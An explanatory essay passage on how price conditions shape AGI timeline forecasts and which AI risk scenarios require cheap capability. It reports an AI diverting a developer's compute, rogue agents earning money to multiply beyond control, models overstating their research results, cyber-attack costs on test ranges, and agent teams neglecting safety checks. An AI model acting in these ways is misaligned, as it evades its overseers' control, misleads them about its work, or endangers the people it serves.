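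The same survey's questions about 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry, did not include price. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year. The dates forecast for these tasks are therefore not comparable with the 2047 date, which depends on machines being cheaper than people.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their forecast for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) defines AGI with two price conditions. People must be able to train it "quickly and affordably", and it must do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". A model that costs a penny to run but $10,000 to retrain for each laboratory might meet the second condition and fail the first.

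*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, relies on a milestone called the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as the point when an AI company can use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers and spends $10 billion a year on compute. To reach the milestone, it must get a year of work from the equivalent of 900,000 top engineers for $500 million, or about $560 per engineer. If the compute budget doubles, so does the allowed price, so the company could reach the milestone by buying more chips without improving its AI. Lifland and Jurkovic treat the condition as being 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best people, which is a looser standard than this company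 would face.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. This definition does not mention cost. The project later described the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That description takes cost into account, since the company would weigh its spending on AI against the engineers' salaries.

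A commenter on the AI Futures Project site objected that no company faces this choice, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether the milestone had been reached. The project accepted the weakness and asked for a better test. Another commenter suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. That is easier to measure, but spending can change when usefulness doesn't. If agents became ten times cheaper and the company used no more of them, its AI spending would fall even though the agents did the same work.

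The AI Futures Model also has a milestone with no price condition in its main definition, an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Under that definition, a system that cost $1 million an hour would qualify.

Anthropic forecasts "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of it by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic's definition sets no price per task, but it implies one, because the computers that trained the model must be able to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If those computers cost $10 billion a year and ran just one million copies, each copy would cost $1.14 an hour. At ten times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost 11 cents.

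The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts with and without a cost limit. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all desk work at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It also forecasts when a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, regardless of cost.

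| Event | Highest price allowed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | Below human cost | Even odds by 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | Below human cost | Even odds by 2116 |
| AGI in the Open Philanthropy contest | About human cost | 10% to 45% by 2043, according to the judges |
| AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute survey | Five times human cost | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
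| Superhuman coder | About a thirtieth of human cost | Medians of 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2030 (Lifland), as of April 2025 |
| Automated Coder | Not stated in the short definition | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and late 2029 (Lifland), as of April 2026 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | None | Median of 2030 |

The superhuman coder has the strictest price condition but one of the earliest dates, because it only has to write code. The range of work a definition covers evidently affects the date more than the price does. The 20-year gap between the two Forecasting Research Institute medians is further evidence of this. If prices fell fivefold a year, a price condition could add 20 years only if the first AGI cost about 100 trillion times as much as a person.

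Eli Lifland's and Daniel Kokotajlo's Automated Coder dates are 17 months apart, and price doesn't explain this gap either. Lifland thinks the AI must reach an 80% time horizon of about 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo thinks one year is enough. This disagreement accounts for 14 of the 17 months.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when people would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the method, which starts with the amount of computation the human brain does. Cotra used this to estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable neural network, and assumed the requirement would fall each year as algorithms improved. The forecast date was the first year in which someone would be willing to pay for enough computation. Cotra repeated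 the calculation for several "anchors", including one based on all the computation in the brains of animals throughout evolution, and took a weighted average of the results.

This method estimates when somebody could and would pay to train the system, but not whether the finished system would cost less than a person doing the same work.

The wait for enough training compute is calculated in the same way as the cost lag. If training needs G times as much effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) as developers now use, and the amount they use grows by a factor of k each year, the wait is log G ÷ log k years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the gap in 2020 at about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold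 a year. If growth were constant, the gap would close in about 22 years (by 2042) at the slower rate and about 12 years (by 2032) at the faster one.

Cotra's full model gave a median in the early 2050s, and Davidson's gave 2043. In 2025, John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, and the median moved to 2030.

Cotra's estimates of spending and of the price of computing have been fairly accurate. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, or about 70% progress a year, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency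 gains. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller error in the same direction.

Another doubtful input is Cotra's assumption that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based it partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But removing the adjustment would bring the date forward by only 4.5 years at the growth Cotra expected, or 2.4 years at the actual rate.

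In the model, a fall in investment would also delay AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten guessed that the delay would be only a year or two, since Google could buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on. Another replied that nobody would build new chip factories, so the supply of computing would stop accelerating. In the extreme case, training runs would stop growing and only algorithms would improve. Effective compute would then grow threefold a year instead of 10.7-fold, which would more than double any remaining wait.

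### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 into ten steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
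| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Without the $25 condition, the other nine probabilities multiply to 2.5%. Cost also affects the steps on robots and chip production, and removing them too raises the result to 9%. That is close to the 10% given by the most sceptical contest judge, but it is the probability of a much weaker event, in which AGI could be expensive, scarce and unable to do physical work.

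The 16% combines a guess about how much computing an AGI needs with a guess about how much cheaper computing will become. For the first, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and spread their probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude, from far below the brain to far above it. For the second, they give the smallest useful improvement, about tenfold, a 98% chance and a hundredfold improvement a 48% chance.

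The result is sensitive to rounding. Combinations costing a few dollars an hour or less have a total probability of about 16%, and those costing almost exactly $25 an hour account for another ten percentage points. Counting the second group as successes would raise the step's probability to 26% and the final estimate to 0.64%.

### Does AI need as much computing as a brain?

In 2023, Nvidia's leading AI chip, the H100, did about 10^15 useful operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that matching a brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, assuming each chip costs $2.50 an hour. At the upper end, the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour, and they see no way for cheaper energy or better transistors to lower that cost enough within 20 years.

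Their figure for the brain is at the top of the range in an earlier study by Joseph Carlsmith, 10^15 to 10^21 operations a second. They raise the usual low estimates by three orders of magnitude because, in one study, it took a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. They add two more because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. These arguments about brains are reasonable, but the choice of figure greatly affects the price. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a brain's worth of computing would have cost $2.50 an hour in 2023, already a tenth of the target.

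If we assume that each order of magnitude in Carlsmith's range is equally likely to be what an AGI needs, and keep Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own forecast for chips, the probability of the $25 step rises from 16% to 37%, and the final estimate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%.

Today's agents provide a more direct test. In METR's task records, leading agents did software work for about 3% of the human price, or $3.60 for work that would take a person an hour. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $3.60 buys about 1.4 hours on an H100, which would use about 15 cents of electricity. In that time, the chip does between 1/700,000 and 1/70,000 of the computing that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a brain does in an hour. The $3.60 leaves out failed attempts, and token prices may be below cost, but neither could explain more than a small part of the gap.

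The comparison shows that long, skilled tasks can take far less computing than a brain might use. It doesn't show what a complete AGI would need, because these agents can't do every job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated one reason for the savings. A person answering calls has to keep brain areas for smell and athletic reflexes running, while a machine can leave them out. They were nearly certain that if AGI became cheap by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing than a brain, but they thought this unlikely.

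With the evidence now available, 16% looks much too low. But even setting this step to 100% would raise the final probability only to 2.5%, so anyone who finds 0.4% absurd must also disagree with other steps. For example, also raising the first two steps to 90% each would bring it to 8.4%.

### The trouble with multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they argue that the steps are general enough to cover every plausible route, and that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For instance, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does.

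When estimating the chance that a step succeeds, it is very hard to account fully for earlier successes by intuition. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI research goes extremely well, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 50% chance. A forecaster who considers the steps one at a time would give each 58%, which implies a 0.4% chance that all ten succeed. The correct figure is 7%, nearly all of it from the case where research goes extremely well. After several successes, the forecaster should suspect that research is going extremely well and give the remaining steps close to 90%.

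The 2043 deadline also makes the steps depend on one another. If the algorithms arrive in 2041, a two-year war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would push AGI past the deadline, whereas if they arrive in 2030, the chip industry would have a decade to recover. An early success therefore makes each later obstacle less serious. Cheap AI could also help people design robots and chips.

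Multiplying the ten estimates still helps forecasters find where they disagree. Two forecasters who arrive at 1% and 30% can compare their estimates for each step and may find that they disagree mainly about robots. But the method gives little reason to trust the final figure to within a factor of ten.

### From the first version to a cheap one

A forecaster can add the cost lag to the date of the first capable system to get a date for a cheap one. Suppose a system that can do nearly all desk work first appears at the start of 2030 and costs 100 times as much as a person. The table gives the year it would meet each of three price conditions, with the lag in brackets.

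| Yearly fall in price | Five times human cost | Human cost | A thirtieth of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2032 (2.7 years) | 2034 (4.2 years) | 2037 (7.3 years) |
| 5 times | 2031 (1.9 years) | 2032 (2.9 years) | 2034 (5.0 years) |
| 10 times | 2031 (1.3 years) | 2032 (2.0 years) | 2033 (3.5 years) |

With no price condition, the date is 2030 in every row. Four forecasters could therefore agree about the technology and still give dates up to seven years apart.

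The lag disappears if the first version is cheap enough. A system that started at half the human cost would meet the first two conditions at once and reach a thirtieth of human cost 1.7 years later if prices fell fivefold a year. A system that started at 3% of human cost, like the agents on METR's software tasks, would meet all three conditions in 2030.

The starting price may also vary greatly between tasks. Suppose that when a system first becomes capable of all 1,000 tasks in an economy, it does 970 of them for less than people and the other 30 at 1,000 times the human cost. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* requires AI to be cost-effective in more than 95% of economic activity. If the tasks are equally valuable, the system meets that definition at once. The definition in the survey of AI researchers covers every task, so the system doesn't meet it until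 the price of the other 30 falls to the human cost, which takes 4.3 years if the price falls fivefold each year.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast includes time for agents to become cheaper and faster. Lifland estimated that agents starting at human cost and speed would take 6.9 months to become 30 times cheaper and faster. In one of their two models, they cut this to 4 months because the agents METR had tested were already, on average, 5 to 10 times cheaper than people.

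These lags are probably too short. A 30-fold fall in cost over 6.9 months is about 370-fold a year. That is within the range Epoch AI found for prices per token, but far above the 5- to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for the cost of running whole benchmarks. If costs fell fivefold a year, agents that began 5 to 10 times cheaper than people would need 8 to 13 months to become 30 times cheaper, before considering speed. That is well within Lifland and Jurkovic's range of half a month to 30 months.

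### Does AI-driven research shorten the lag?

The table's figures hold only if prices keep falling at a steady rate. If AI speeds up the research that makes AI cheaper, the lag will shrink. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of answering the science questions fell 5.3-fold a year, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of 3.2 in that fall. If algorithms improved twice as fast, their factor would be 3.2², or about 10, and the total fall would be about 17-fold a year. A thousandfold price gap would then close in 2.4 years instead of 4.1.

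METR found evidence of a similar doubling in the pace of improvement, though in ability and not in price. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks. The rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thinks most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

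OpenAI's published record of pre-training loss, measured on its own code, points the same way. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. But developers can lower loss with better methods or more computing, and only better methods make an existing capability cheaper.

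In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, although they had already been exposed to the method.

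The findings are compatible because an AI can speed up a research team without coming up with the team's best ideas. At Anthropic, people could choose the direction and leave much of the coding and testing to AI, whereas Epoch AI's models had to find the idea themselves, on a budget that would be tiny for a leading company.

This difference may matter less for prices than for new capabilities. Much of the work of making a model cheaper uses known methods, such as distilling it into a smaller one or improving the software that serves it, and a computer can measure whether the new version is as accurate and costs less. AI could therefore shorten the cost lag even if it remains poor at inventing training methods. But companies may also use the extra research capacity to build more expensive systems, so the newest capabilities could still start out far above the human price.

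The effect of AI on research is a much larger source of uncertainty than price in estimating when the first capable system will arrive. The AI Futures Model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the same forecasters' previous model, mainly because they changed how they modeled AI's effect on the speed of research. Their earlier adjustment for cost and speed had added only four months.

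## Which risk scenarios need cheap capability

The date that matters depends on which risk a forecaster is worried about. An AI system that costs ten times as much as a person won't replace many workers, but a government could still use it to design a weapon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider cost irrelevant to a catastrophe that has to happen only once. They contrast this with the harm AI does by performing huge numbers of ordinary tasks, which requires systems cheap enough for wide use.

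Suppose AI work costs $500 an hour and people do comparable work for $50. A secret project of 20,000 hours would cost $10 million, which many governments and companies could pay. Replacing a million people who each work 2,000 hours a year would cost $1 trillion a year and save only $100 billion in wages. If AI work fell to $25 an hour, the project would cost $500,000, a saving that makes little difference to a government. But replacing the workers would cost $50 billion a year, half their wages.

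| Scenario | Capability it needs | What a lower price changes |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic act by a rich actor | Affordable to a single payer | Very little |
| Misuse by poorly funded actors | Affordable on a small budget | How many people could attempt it |
| Mass replacement of labour | Cost-competitive in most kinds of work | Whether it happens |
| AI systems that earn their own compute | Able to earn more than they cost to run | Whether copies multiply or die out |
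| Concentration of power | Either too expensive for rivals or cheap enough to replace people's cooperation | Who gains power |
| Accidents among many interacting systems | Cheap enough for many systems to run at once | How many systems interact |

### One act by a rich actor

A risk scenario that involves a single act needs only one actor willing to pay for it, and that actor can spend far more per task than an ordinary user. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that someone who cares about only a few tasks could use 100,000 times the normal inference compute on each. An answer that normally costs 10 cents would then cost $10,000. The extra compute might produce results that other users would not see until a later generation of models, but the gains are limited because scores level off as compute increases.

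An AI system that acted against its developer might not need a budget. The developer already pays for the chips, so the system would only have to divert some computing power from its assigned work.

Price matters mainly because a catastrophe usually takes more than one task. Someone has to design a weapon, build it, test it and deliver it, and most of these steps need materials and people as well as computing. If a project has 10,000 tasks and each takes $10,000 of computing, the computing alone costs $100 million, which rules out almost everyone except states and large companies. They can often hire experts instead, so AI adds most to the danger when no expert could or would do the work. Price matters least when the hard part is a single problem whose solution is easy to check.

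### Attacks on a small budget

Whether attackers with little money can act could depend on price. The best measurements come from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

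In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported results for this range in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before Kimi K3, reached step 11.

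AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for some slightly older models. It pairs each open-weight model with a closed model that did about as well on a set of shorter security tasks. The price per task below covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Models compared | Price of a 100-million-token range attempt | Price per solved short task |
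|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At $150 an hour, the human expert's 20 hours would cost $3,000. If an attempt by a leading model cost $200 and six in ten succeeded, each successful attack would cost about $330 on average. Few criminals would find either sum a serious obstacle. The cheapest models are less of a threat than one would expect from their prices, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for security work even when it came out. An attacker could buy 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but all 71 might fail.

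Token budgets matter more on hard tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even so, an attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI and Irregular, a security company, also measured the cost per success (the cost-of-pass). On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, because small budgets produced almost no successes. It then rose as more of the tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong.

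Models can also do more and more on a small budget. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI kept the token limit at 2.5 million, so the growth did not come from using more tokens.

Finding a new flaw in widely used software costs more than attacking a practice network. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, cites a search in which about 1,000 runs of Anthropic's Mythos model cost just under $20,000 and found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. Each run cost about $20, but nobody could know in advance which one would succeed, so a searcher would need to budget closer to $20,000. That is too much for most amateurs but not for an organised criminal group.

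At these prices, access to a capable model is a bigger obstacle than money. Developers of closed models can monitor their users and ban them, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on its security tests, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) independently judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at security work as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The strongest closed models made a large jump in April 2026, which may have widened the gap again. In a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the leading models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

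These results probably overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company. The range has no active defenders, it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers ensured that a route to the goal exists. Defenders can also use AI, although *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) stresses that every step an agent takes in day-to-day security work uses up budget. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while a firm that receives 10,000 security alerts a day has to examine them all. Examining them costs $182,500 a year at 5 cents an alert, and $18,250 at half a cent. Cheaper AI may therefore help defenders more than it helps an attacker with one target, who could already afford the attack. An attacker with thousands of targets benefits from lower prices as defenders do.

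### Replacing workers

Employers will replace most workers only if AI is cost-competitive in most kinds of work, and Ord argues that the first human-level systems may not be cost-competitive. If developers reach human level by using much more inference compute, the systems could at first cost more than the people they match. Policymakers could then see demonstrations of the systems, and researchers could study them, before the systems changed the economy.

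There would also be fewer copies. Ord points out that if each copy needed 100 times as much inference compute, the chips that trained the model could run only 1% as many. A cheap system would also earn profits that its owner could spend on more chips and copies, but a system that costs more than a person would not start this cycle.

This extra time lasts only as long as the cost lag. Software may have no such lag, because agents already do many software tasks for far less than people charge.

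Some workers could also lose their jobs long before AI is cheaper than the average worker. A system that costs $100 an hour would undercut a consultant who charges $300, even though it costs more than an assistant who earns $30. Employers may also pay extra for work that continues overnight. The price condition is therefore a good guide to when most jobs are at risk, but the first large losses could come well before it is met.

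### AI systems that pay for their own computing

An AI system that escaped human control would need chips to run on, and it would have to pay for them unless it stole them. METR (2024) considered whether such "rogue" agents could multiply by earning money and acquiring more hardware. It concluded that nothing decisive would stop them from growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people, because even fairly weak agents seemed to have many ways to make money. METR had expected them to struggle to earn enough.

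Growth of this kind is very sensitive to price. Suppose each copy earns r dollars a month and costs c dollars a month to run. If the copies spend all their income on running more copies, their number is multiplied by r ÷ c every month.

| Income ÷ computing cost | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 280 remain after a year |
| 1.1 | They reach one million in about six years |
| 1.5 | They reach one million in about 17 months |

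A 20% cut in the price of computing would raise a ratio of 0.9 to about 1.1 and turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Few other scenarios have such a sharp threshold.

If agents could charge human prices for work like METR's software tasks, their income would be more than 30 times their computing cost. But a rogue agent would have to compete with companies that legally sell the same work from similar models. As those companies cut their prices, the rogue agent's income would fall towards the cost of computing. It would also have extra expenses, because it would have to hide and would have no legal identity to sign a contract or open a bank account. Demand would further limit how many copies could support themselves. If computing cost $1,500 a month per copy, a million copies would have to earn $18 billion a year to keep running.

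The price cuts since 2024 have therefore made a copy cheaper to run, but they have also lowered what it could charge for honest work. Lawful companies don't compete for income from fraud and theft, so METR's conclusion is more convincing for agents that support themselves through crime than for agents that sell ordinary services.

### Whether a lead bought with money lasts

If the best AI remains expensive, the few companies and governments that can pay for it may gain power over everyone else. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that such a lead will shrink even though the leader's effective compute grows faster. They compare a leading developer, whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who always has $1,000 for a training run. Because both benefit from better chips and algorithms, the meek developer's effective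 compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold.

Loss can't fall below a certain floor, however much compute a developer uses. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the part of the loss above that floor falls as effective compute raised to the power −0.155. The leader gets close to the floor first, but the meek developer eventually does too. With these numbers, the gap between their losses is widest about 3.3 years after the two start level, and then narrows. With an exponent from an older study, it is widest after about ten years.

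Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper that shares authors with the earlier one, show that the result depends on how one measures capability. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer uses effective training compute C. They assume that P is smooth enough to have a derivative and never falls as C rises. Two developers start with the same compute C₀. The meek developer's compute is multiplied by a every year and the leader's by b, where b > a > 1. The metric P is "meek" if

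P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows,

whatever the values of a, b and C₀. If it isn't meek, it is "mighty", and some gap can last forever, although it need not grow.

Every metric with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0% to 100%, is meek. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same ceiling.

For a metric with no upper limit, the boundary between meek and mighty is log log C. If the metric grows regularly enough, it is meek, meaning the gap between the two developers closes, exactly when P(C) ÷ log log C tends to zero. Let a and b be the yearly growth factors of the meek developer's and the leader's compute. Since log(bᵗC₀) equals t log b + log C₀, the ratio between the logarithms of their compute approaches log b ÷ log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. If compute grows 3.8-fold a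 year for the meek developer and 11.4-fold for the leader, the difference settles at about 0.60 (in natural logarithms). Because log log C grows extremely slowly, even a metric that rises by one point with each tenfold increase in compute is mighty, and at these growth rates its gap widens by almost half a point every year.

One set of assumptions can produce both outcomes. Fogelson and colleagues start both developers level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months, and the meek developer follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

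| Years after GPT-4 | Success on a one-hour task, leader | Success on a one-hour task, meek | Time horizon, leader | Time horizon, meek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 | Over 99.99% | 99% | 154,000 hours | 250 hours |

The gap in accuracy peaks at about 34 points after three and a half years and then almost disappears, while the gap in task length keeps growing. These figures are illustrative, and actual time horizons have grown faster. The meek model will eventually be good enough for a firm that only needs one-hour jobs done, but a firm that wants to hand over a project worth decades of human work will still need the leader's model.

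Policy should depend on whether a danger arises at a fixed level of capability or from having more capability than others. Some dangers depend on crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. A developer with little compute will eventually reach any fixed threshold that the leader can reach, so restricting a rival's chips only delays the danger, and governments need to use that time to prepare defences. Gundlach and colleagues call the years before a capability spreads a "governance window", when regulators have only a few developers to watch. Where more capability always brings an advantage, controls on chips can preserve a lead for much longer, but the leaders may gain a great deal of power.

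A theorem about the distant future offers limited reassurance to anyone who is behind now, because a large lead held for three or four years could be enough to win a war or make a government impossible to remove. Many contests also depend on relative strength. Anyone with a phone can now run a chess program that beats the world champion, but that program still loses to a stronger one. The convergence argument also assumes that better algorithms reach all developers, but leading companies can keep some of theirs secret.

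Cheap capability could also concentrate power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. If machines do this work more cheaply than people, a ruler who controls enough of them no longer needs the public's cooperation. Giving every citizen an equally clever model on a laptop wouldn't help much, because the ruler could run millions of copies and would control the weapons.

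### Accidents among many systems

Agents that behave well alone may behave badly when they interact. Low prices let people run more agents, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form almost 500,000.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program could do both. Catching 95% of the cases in the test would mean treating at least 27 of the 100 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, for an average of at least $1,445.

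Single agents put more weight on safety than teams did. Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, three points, in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

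Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice the missed cases, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap and a smaller share of the gap on the news task.

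Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one of the eight programmers responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This doesn't require extra agents, so a company has little reason to skip it to save money.

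Those teams shared a goal, but agents that work for different people may also compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in four settings with a shared resource. In one, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 82% to 25%.

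Better rules can remove the disadvantage of teams compared with a single coordinator. In a simulated clinic where each patient had an agent, clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%. But Paliskara and colleagues needed different remedies in different settings, so a fix that works in a clinic may not work elsewhere.

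Another problem is that agents running on the same model tend to react in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents chose routes after receiving the same forecast about other drivers. More than half of the 240 people had average journeys of under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. Low prices could make this problem worse if they lead everyone to buy the same model.

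Groups of agents can coordinate better when each agent sees something different. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services. They could complete all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose one service and at least two chose the other. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, the overall share of agents choosing each service was about the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from a better split within each group.

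These experiments also show that accidents don't require very cheap AI. Nine agents were enough to produce large failures, and a hospital or power company could afford nine expensive agents. Lower prices mainly affect how often such systems interact and how many fail at once.

This complicates the case for modular systems, such as Drexler's collection of bounded services. Splitting a job between components limits the damage any one of them can do, because none needs every skill and permission. For example, a component that only reads medical records can't order drugs. Engineers can also test or replace each component separately. But each component may do its own part correctly while nobody checks the whole. The sepsis teams failed in this way, and the same model did better when one agent was responsible for everything.

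### Expensive inference and the rules for AI

Ord argues that regulation will have to change if developers improve AI mainly by using more compute for each task instead of training larger models. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ calculations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a Californian law. By Ord's estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations, which is below both thresholds, might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much compute for each task.

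Expensive inference would also make model weights, the trained parameters, less worth stealing, because a thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for every use. Open-weight models would matter less too, since a free download is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it. Governments would find it harder to track powerful AI by watching the largest data centres, because inference can be spread over many smaller ones. Access to AI would also become less equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless person drink the same Coke. Ord thinks this is no longer true of AI.

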